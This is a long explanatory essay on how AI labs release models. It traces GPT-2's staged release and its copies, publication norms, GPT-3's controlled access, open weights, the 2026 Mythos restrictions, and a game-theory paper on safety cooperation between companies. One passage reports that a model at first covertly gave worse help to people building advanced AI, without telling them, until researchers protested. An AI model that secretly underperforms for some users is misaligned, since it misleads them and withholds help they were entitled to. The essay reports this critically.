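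Leahy's copy was much worse than GPT-2, so withholding it probably denied attackers very little. The episode is better evidence about the precedent OpenAI hoped to set. Leahy had not fully accepted the company's warning about GPT-2, but he did not want to become the famous example of someone who refused to cooperate.

#### The Brown University copy

On 20 August, OpenAI observed that nobody had yet publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one, under the title *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. On tests, their model generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. According to the newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI*, neither had a background in language modelling.

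They used $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane they had wasted most of it. They trained ten models, and the first was the best. He thought that someone who already knew what to do, and could wait more than a month, might manage it for less than $10,000.

#### Salesforce's CTRL

In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to control than GPT-2. For example, a user could ask for text in the style of an online forum about conspiracy theories. The researchers said they had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation with members from companies and charities. Its staff had given them a list of questions to consider but had not recommended releasing the model. Salesforce kept its answers confidential, and Shevlane judged that this part of the process was mostly for show.

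#### Google's free computing

All four teams trained their models on Google's cloud computing service, and Google supplied much of the computing for free. Programmers have to write the code for a large model for a particular type of chip. A public version of GPT-2 that ran on Google's own chips therefore gave anyone who wanted to build on it a reason to rent those chips instead of buying from NVIDIA, the leading maker of graphics chips.

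Leahy had nearly given up because his chips did not have enough memory. When he mentioned this to Google's team, they offered him a much larger system. The same team helped Gokaslan and Cohen but, according to Gokaslan, asked them to release their model quietly. NVIDIA responded in August by publishing code that made it easier to train such models on its chips.

OpenAI had counted on the cost of training to limit the number of copies. But many companies could afford that cost, and two of the largest sellers of AI hardware had a commercial reason to lower it for everyone else.

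### The companies that held models back

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Most had published nothing. Over the following months, several companies also withheld larger models of their own. The reasons below come mostly from Shevlane.

| Organisation | Model | What it withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2 model | Any version larger than OpenAI had released | It thought that going first would be unfair to OpenAI |
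| AI21 Labs | HAIM | All but a 345-million-parameter version | Respect for OpenAI's view, although it thought the risk exaggerated |
| NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | The weights, but not the code | Fear of bad publicity, according to Cameron |
| Facebook and Harvard | A 1.4-billion-parameter model for research on detection | The weights | Unclear |
| Microsoft | DialoGPT, a chatbot | A small piece of code for generating replies | The risk of offensive replies |
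| Google | A chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters | The weights | Concerns about safety and bias |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG, 17 billion parameters | The weights | The risks of text generation, according to Cameron |

Facebook also withheld a poker program, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online.

Hugging Face and AI21 said outright that they were following OpenAI. The evidence for the others is weaker. Cameron worked for OpenAI and had an interest in believing that competitors had followed its example, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved. Not every act of restraint was effective, as one of DialoGPT's authors linked to other people's replacements for the withheld code.

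Shevlane argued that companies could restrain their researchers more easily than universities could, because companies review papers before publication, can stop them, and employ lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worry about risk. Companies could also coordinate with one another. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for possible misuse. They did not agree, but one guest, who had recently designed a major laboratory's review process, left intending to look into adding such a check.

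Shevlane's later job at DeepMind gives him an interest in concluding that companies are good at controlling AI. But his opinion doesn't change what happened in 2019, when students published the first full-sized copy of GPT-2 and most of the companies held back, with the exception of Salesforce.

### How long was the delay?

Shevlane estimated that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. The range depends on what counts as available. The lower figure probably refers to Grover, since people could get its largest version from late May by sending a plausible email. The Brown copy appeared a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and CTRL appeared in the seventh month.

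He called the result a partial success. Several capable groups had waited for OpenAI, which many researchers had thought impossible. But others knowingly published equivalent models, and so many people could afford to build one that OpenAI could not persuade them all. An assistant professor at New York University had said that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. That estimate was roughly right about the work involved, but a comparable model took three times as long to appear online.

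From 22 August, withholding the full model did almost nothing to keep the technology from attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already public, and said it had finished the staged release as planned to give other developers a complete test case. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies had also contributed to the decision to release.

The estimate of four to seven months compares the staged release with publishing everything in February. OpenAI could also have withheld the model quietly, and then the copies might have taken longer. The mystery attracted Leahy, while Zellers's team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models when they could not get adequate access. Howard argued that in technology the hard part is usually showing that something is possible, and OpenAI had done that in its announcement.

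It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. OpenAI's partners used the time to produce evidence on credibility and extremism. But detection remained too inaccurate to rely on, and OpenAI knew of no attackers who were waiting for a better model.

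### The dispute over the decision

Many academics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine GPT-2, and it was about to raise money from investors. Some researchers feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and a collapse in funding for the whole field. Howard replied that GPT-2 astonished every layperson he had spoken to, and that the public had good reason to discuss it even if specialists found the method unremarkable.

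The interviews partly support the accusation. OpenAI's staff did want attention, because they hoped to change how other laboratories published. But they had been worrying about the model in private for months, so publicity was not their only motive. Shevlane pointed out that any laboratory warning that its model can do something new and dangerous will look boastful, because it is also claiming to have achieved something new.

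Critics also doubted that GPT-2, mainly a larger version of an earlier model, was new enough to need special treatment. On one standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia, it improved the record from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), and a researcher joked that this 0.8 must be what made it dangerous. AI usually advances in small steps, so a developer can rarely identify one model as the point where a risk begins.

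OpenAI answered that what mattered was how coherent GPT-2's writing had become over a page or more, which test scores didn't measure. Others thought the writing was still too unreliable to help a propagandist. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* countered that fake news had never needed to be consistent, because it only has to repeat roughly what the headline says.

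However, concentrating on what was new had the drawback of giving surveillance less attention. Governments could use language models to monitor what people write, but withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference because Google's earlier BERT model was already about as good at classifying text. OpenAI's announcement therefore concentrated on text generation.

Researchers' strongest complaint was that OpenAI had denied them access. Only four groups had partnerships, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases. When Zellers's team asked for access, OpenAI offered a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version. The team could not get the weights or change how the model chose its words, so it could not study how an attacker might evade detection. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copies,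 because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output.

One reply is that access to a model does not always lead to a defence. Grover's detectors would protect people only if websites ran them on everything users posted. Another OpenAI employee told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use GPT-2 to bring down a government, which was a question for disinformation experts. Shevlane accepted both points but still thought the lack of access had weakened the scheme, partly because it drove researchers to build copies.

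*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board, instead of the developer, choose who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of people, and they would not have to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

Some people dismissed the staged release entirely because GPT-2 was easy to copy. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful in this case but might set a precedent. Clark defended it on similar grounds, saying that AI developers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

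Salesforce's researchers made a more general argument against holding developers responsible. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, far more than Howard's figure, whereas adapting an existing model to a new task could cost as little as $3. Since so many people could change a model after its release, they thought its effects depended mainly on those users. The OpenAI employee drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost. If training a model is expensive and adapting one is cheap, the developer has more influence than anyone else until it publishes the weights, and almost none afterwards. That influence also ends once someone else can afford to train an equivalent model, which took about half a year for GPT-2.

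## What did GPT-2 change in the way AI models are released?

Few developers imitated the staged release of GPT-2, but the episode mattered in two other ways. First, researchers began to debate publication norms, meaning shared expectations about which research outputs to publish, when and to whom, though the resulting rules have rarely prevented publication. Second, OpenAI moved to controlled access, selling the use of its next model, GPT-3, while keeping the weights private. Other leading companies did the same, though they had a commercial reason to do so regardless of GPT-2.

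### Publication norms after 2019

Many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner in March 2019 as an early attempt to find common ground.

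*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes an event where guests played the review board of an imaginary company deciding whether to publish a breakthrough, such as a program that found software flaws automatically. They concluded that if one laboratory held back, others would probably publish something similar within months or years, so the value of a delay depended on what defenders did with the time. Many guests also thought it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to withhold the finished result.

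A survey of 20 AI researchers afterwards, which Leibowicz and colleagues called unscientific, found them divided. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

In 2021, Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Its six recommendations did not cover when a laboratory should withhold a model. They said that researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and should make such discussion normal. Research managers should review consequences earlier and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

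### The NeurIPS impact statements

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already tried something similar in 2020, when it required authors to submit a "broader impact statement" about their work's possible effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) explains that the statement did not count towards the page limit, and that reviewers could flag a paper for ethics specialists to examine.

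GPT-2 was not the main source of this idea. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed such statements in 2018, and one of the NeurIPS organisers told Shevlane that their paper had persuaded the committee. The ethics reviews were a response to complaints about papers at the 2019 conference, including one on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice.

About 90% of the 2020 papers included a statement instead of declaring that the requirement did not apply, and the average statement was seven sentences long. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers, four of which the conference rejected on ethical grounds. In 2021 the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers but rejected only one paper on those grounds, and accepted eight others on condition that the authors made changes.

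Often, only the wording changed. One 2021 paper described a method for identifying people from how they play chess, which might also identify them from how they write. The organisers asked for a fuller discussion of the risks. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting first, and NeurIPS accepted the paper without changes to the method. Shevlane concluded that the system had more effect on how researchers wrote about risk than on the risk itself.

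He explained that a conference is badly placed to do more. Most papers offer a small, general improvement that nobody can connect to a particular harm, and a conference can't control how people use a paper after it is published. Many authors also resented the exercise. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one said in a survey.

The organisers of the 2021 conference replied that they wanted to educate researchers, not police them. Shevlane did not measure whether the statements changed how researchers thought, so he may have missed an effect. Ashurst and colleagues' *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) lists him in its references as a co-author of a 2020 guide to writing the statements, so he was not hostile to them from the start.

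Since 2021, NeurIPS has used a checklist in place of the compulsory statement on broader impacts. Its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to write a separate section on broader impacts. The checklist can take very little effort to complete. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about social impacts and adds two sentences saying where to find the discussion.

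Some of the ideas behind the GPT-2 release survive in these rules. The checklist guidance reproduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests "gated release of models" as one way to reduce harm, and the NeurIPS ethics code asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards that allow controlled use. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language research conferences, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Since 2025, completed checklists have appeared alongside accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

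### GPT-3 and controlled access

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took more than 100 times as much compute to train. In June OpenAI offered it to customers through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another. OpenAI kept the model's weights. A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and sent back a continuation of the text.

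This gave OpenAI control that it had lacked with GPT-2. Developers needed its approval to launch a product. The rules prohibited political uses, automated posting on social media and sensitive uses such as credit checks. Staff sometimes tried a product themselves and asked for changes, and they could cut off a developer who broke the rules. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI wrote software to look for misuse. One program picked out political text, which might reveal an attempt to produce election propaganda.

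Two cases from Shevlane's dissertation show how well the monitoring worked. In 2021 OpenAI detected that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It told the game's makers to add a filter, which also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". But OpenAI did not intervene in the summer of 2020, when a student, Liam Porr, borrowed someone else's access and published self-help articles by GPT-3 almost daily for two weeks, stopping only when he chose to. One article reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Nothing in the articles looked improper, because the deception was in passing them off as human work.

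In a 2022 paper, Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights. He saw two advantages over staged release. First, the developer can allow one use of a model and forbid another. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only choose which size to publish, and a larger version was better at almost everything, harmful or not. Second, the developer can change the rules as it learns, or withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

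Structured access also partly addressed the strongest complaint about GPT-2, that researchers could not study it. Anyone with an account could test GPT-3's behaviour, and many academics did. But they still could not examine its internal workings, and their access depended on OpenAI's permission.

Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and later joined Hugging Face, placed these options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023):

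| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | BLOOM, from an international research project |

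The scale of access shows that a developer has more choices than releasing a model or withholding it. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it is a timetable, not a level of access. GPT-2, for example, moved along the scale during 2019 until the full model was available to download.

### Why GPT-3 was harder to copy

Controlled access works only while people cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, later wanted to publish a copy of GPT-3 so that safety researchers could study it. He helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to do so.

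Leahy could not have copied GPT-3 alone, because a model that large has to be split across many machines. He told Shevlane that the work needed perhaps five to ten good engineers. Google's free computing had been enough to copy GPT-2 but was not enough for GPT-3. A cloud company called CoreWeave then offered to buy chips for the project, but a global shortage delayed them. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

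No model as large as GPT-3 was free to download until BLOOM appeared in July 2022, more than two years after OpenAI's paper. The equivalent wait for GPT-2 had been six months. One OpenAI employee had expected the lead to last "a year, at best". Running a model of that size took hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so for most people the paid service was easier to use than a free download would have been.

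OpenAI also had to stop customers from using GPT-3's answers to train a copy. The probabilities a model gives to each possible next word are especially useful for training a copy, so by default the service showed only the top five. OpenAI also limited how much each customer could use the service.

### Safety or profit?

Profit alone would also have been reason enough to withhold GPT-3's weights, since few customers pay for a model they can download. When OpenAI launched the service, it gave three reasons for not publishing the model: first, sales would help pay for its research; second, large models were hard for most people to run; and third, a service made it easier to respond to misuse.

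An employee told Shevlane that the service began in early 2020 as an internal research tool, and that colleagues then realised they could sell it and that sales would please Microsoft. In September 2020 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, which gave it more access than the public interface did.

The two motives conflicted over publicity. GPT-3's researchers worried about speeding up the race towards more powerful AI, so they delayed their paper and made it deliberately dull. But GPT-3 was also a product that needed customers. In July 2020 early users posted demonstrations of it writing software, and it became one of the most talked-about AI systems yet.

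Profit better explains why OpenAI kept the weights closed, because it would have been reason enough on its own. It explains the approval process less fully, since that process took staff time and turned away paying customers, although fear of bad publicity could partly account for it. By 2023 commercial secrecy had spread well beyond weights. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety.

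### The return of open weights

Other companies had reasons to publish their models' weights. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sharing their data, researchers can examine and alter it, and no single company decides who may use it. A developer that earns its money elsewhere also loses less by giving a model away.

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In July Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's best reasoning models. That month Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

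In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both sizes on the same day rather than in stages, as it had with GPT-2. To measure the worst case before release, its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Testing the larger model directly avoided a weakness of the GPT-2 experiment, in which OpenAI had judged larger models partly by smaller ones.

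Publishing gpt-oss was consistent with OpenAI's commercial interests. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept.

### The 2025 dispute over what GPT-2 had meant

In March 2025 OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, it made sense to practise for AGI by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. It now expected continuous progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

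Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in October 2024, objected publicly. He said the company had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each step, which was entirely consistent with the approach OpenAI now presented as new. He added that the GPT-2 release had not depended on expecting a sudden leap. He accepted that, in hindsight, publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but argued that the caution was not excessive given what people knew in 2019. He also feared that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down.

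Brundage was right about the method OpenAI ended up using, staged release, although OpenAI adopted it only after withholding GPT-2. OpenAI's account also has some support, since its staff had seen withholding the model partly as practice for more dangerous systems. But practising early makes as much sense if progress is steady and researchers need years to change their habits as it does if progress comes in sudden leaps.

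### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the US government

In April 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because the model was so good at hacking. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, access went to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

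On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it was identical to a second new model, Claude Mythos 5, except for its safeguards. Software checked each request, and those about subjects such as hacking or biology were refused or answered by a weaker model. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without those safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its protections (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

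The US government then intervened. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis argues that it creates one in practice. A company may find it hard to treat a request as voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products.

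| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing samples of text, but no known misuse | Thousands of serious software flaws and working attacks on some of them | The government has refused to release information about its testing framework |
| Early access | Four academic partners, for research | More than 50 organisations, mainly to repair software | A limited group |
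| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| How long | Almost nine months | Two months, until a safeguarded model of the same class | An initial period |

The restriction on GPT-2 ended in November 2019, when everyone got the model's weights and could do anything with them. The restriction on Mythos looks shorter, but it was only partly lifted in June 2026, when the public got a service with the most dangerous abilities blocked.

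Anthropic's partners could also make better use of the delay, because a company that learns of a flaw in its browser can fix it. The guests at the 2019 dinner had compared withholding AI research to the computer security practice of giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before announcing it. But GPT-2's partners could study disinformation and still not be able to make the public less susceptible to it.

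Fable 5 also revived the question of motive, because the controls that block hackers can also hold back rivals. At first, Anthropic had the model give worse help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After researchers protested, Anthropic began telling users when the model refuses a request or passes it to a weaker one. The Batch still objected that a company should not stop customers from using its product to compete with it.

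### Was it the same hype again?

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought the public had been fooled by an old tactic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they helped found Anthropic. He accused them of using the same "scare, hype, release" tactic for seven years. Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning about Mythos, and two months later anyone could buy a model of that class.

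Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5, which gives the charge some support, but a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Marcus also observed that the world had not ended. That is weak evidence against the danger, because Anthropic had restricted the model and defenders had used the time to repair software.

The better reply is that people could check much of what Anthropic claimed. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on Firefox browser flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately noticed that AI-written flaw reports had suddenly gone from mostly worthless to useful.

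Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) was more qualified. Using public evidence, it found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had good grounds for caution, and OpenAI had no comparable evidence about GPT-2 in 2019. But Anthropic's most quoted claim, that Mythos had found thousands of flaws, was not the best evidence for caution.

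### How much of this came from GPT-2?

GPT-2's influence is best documented in the debate about publication. The Partnership on AI held its dinner because of GPT-2 and cited the staged release in its guidance two years later. A Lawfare article in October 2019 called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" that had already influenced others. The link to the NeurIPS statements is weak, because Hecht's proposal came before GPT-2 and the organisers said they had followed it.

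Good evidence also links GPT-2 to controlled access. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the GPT-3 service followed up "some unfinished business from GPT-2". Two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, then sold access to similar models under very similar rules. Shevlane found that AI21's name was often hyperlinked to OpenAI's Charter in AI21's terms of use, apparently because whoever drafted them had copied OpenAI's.

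The same people worked on GPT-2 and Mythos, as Marcus noted, but this doesn't prove that one led to the other. Anthropic's founders might have learned from GPT-2 how to restrict a model, or they might already have held the same views about risk. Anthropic's plan could equally plausibly have come from the much older practice of warning software makers about security flaws before telling the public.

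Controlled access also had other causes. Companies already sold software and some AI systems through APIs, and the cost of running GPT-3 would have led most customers to use a service anyway. Without GPT-2, OpenAI would probably still have sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights private. The experience with GPT-2 more likely shaped the conditions of sale, such as the ban on political uses and the review of each product before its launch. One employee told Shevlane that, as far as he knew, few companies with APIs reviewed their customers' products in this way.

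## What did the cooperation paper argue, and have AI companies cooperated?

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in a July 2019 paper that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like, and described conditions that would make cooperation more likely. AI companies have since cooperated mostly in ways that required little sacrifice, such as testing each other's models and sharing information about threats. They have been much less willing to hold back when a rival might not, and when some of them proposed slowing down together in 2026, antitrust law was an obstacle. Little evidence links these efforts to the paper.

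### Why competition might reduce safety

Companies usually have three reasons to make safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages to people who get hurt, and regulators punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues thought all three were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its makers may not know either. Many of the victims would not be customers. A program that wrongly rates defendants as dangerous harms them, but the court that bought it may not notice. A disaster could also cost more than the company could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter it. Regulators would need to understand a technology that changes quickly, and companies could move abroad to escape them.

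A race would weaken these incentives further. If the first company to build a system gains the most, a company can improve its chances of being first by cutting its testing, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, they may finish in much the same order but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also want to be first, but they do not usually race like this. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation and liability had set a minimum safety standard for medicines.

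The idea of a "race to the bottom" in AI came from an earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams trade safety for speed, and the leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. The OpenAI paper, which Shulman commented on in draft, cites this result and adds an explanation of why ordinary incentives might fail and a general analysis of when companies would cooperate.

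The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there might not be one. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think this is often the better position. The paper therefore analyses pessimistic scenarios without predicting them. Evidence since then for a first-mover advantage has been mixed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, to the public in March 2023. Yet by September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Being first with a popular product did not guarantee OpenAI a lasting lead, but companies will still race if they believe that being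 first matters.

### When does it pay to cooperate?

Askell and colleagues used a simple game with two companies. To cooperate is to keep investing an acceptable amount in safety, and to defect is to invest less. Cooperating companies can still compete on everything else. Each letter below is the value of an outcome to the first company:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
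| **Company defects** | c | d |

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d

The left side is the expected value of cooperating and the right side is the expected value of defecting. Suppose that a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Cooperating is then worth 4p, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1−p), or p + 2. The company cooperates if 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

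If outside audits caught companies that cut corners, c, the payoff from defecting against a cooperative rival, would fall. If it fell from 3 to 2, defecting would be worth 2 whatever the rival did, and a company would cooperate if p, the probability that its rival cooperates, exceeded 1/2. But if c were 5, defecting would be worth 3p + 2 and cooperating would be worth 4p. Cooperating would be worth more only if p exceeded 2, which is impossible, so the company would defect however much it trusted its rival. Both companies would then get 2 instead of the 4 they would get by both cooperating, and only a change in the payoffs could lead them to cooperate.

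The formula gives five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table shows how much trust the company needs if one payoff in the first example changes by one point. The illustrations are from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper.

| Factor | Change | Trust needed | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Still 2/3, but easier to reach | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
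| Shared upside | a rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 | Good norms prevent accidents and misuse |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so those that comply lose little if another does not |
| Low advantage | c falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 | A USB connector that departs from the standard won't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | d falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

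(The four payoffs have equal effects only because of the numbers in this example. A footnote in the paper also swaps b and c, which would mean that companies cooperate more readily when betraying a rival pays better. The list in the main text is correct.)

A rise or fall in trust can reinforce itself. If one company sees another cut its testing, it lowers its estimate of p, and once that estimate falls below the threshold, it cuts its own testing too. The other company then has less reason to trust it.

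Adding companies makes cooperation harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of cooperating, and a single defector is enough to spoil the arrangement. The chance that all five cooperate is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That is below the 2/3 in the first example, even though each rival's 90% is above it.

Askell and colleagues listed several simplifications in their analysis. Real companies can cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. The analysis also treats companies as if they cared only about profit. The authors did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way could make it true.

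The game also has only one round, so it understates the chance of cooperation. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. However, the paper notes that very fast progress would make AI development more like a single round, because companies would have little time to respond. This caveat has become more important. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

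### What happened to the four strategies?

The paper recommended four strategies: promoting accurate beliefs about risks and the chances of cooperating, working together on research, opening AI development to more oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. All four are broad, and the authors said detailed advice would be premature.

#### Shared beliefs and public promises

AI companies have made many public statements of shared concern. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

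Such promises should raise each company's estimate of p, but only if it can see that its rivals keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 53% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but compliance that rivals don't know about doesn't build trust.

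#### Joint work

In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum helped create a research fund of more than $10 million, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

In the 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues described two earlier attempts at self-regulation: the nuclear industry's inspection body, which most observers consider a success, and a chemical industry programme called Responsible Care, which did less well. They suggested that the nuclear body worked better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose penalties. The Forum has no such regulator, so in this respect it is closer to Responsible Care.

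Companies have found it easier to cooperate against outside threats. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a letter calling for "collective action" against AI-assisted cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the disclosure a rare joint statement.

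Under the 2019 model, this was an easy case for cooperation. Both companies depend on the same cryptography, so carelessness by either could hurt both (shared downside). Neither could expect to win many customers by publishing a method of attack (low advantage), and the government was closely involved in deciding what to disclose. The companies also did not agree to do less research, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

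#### Openness

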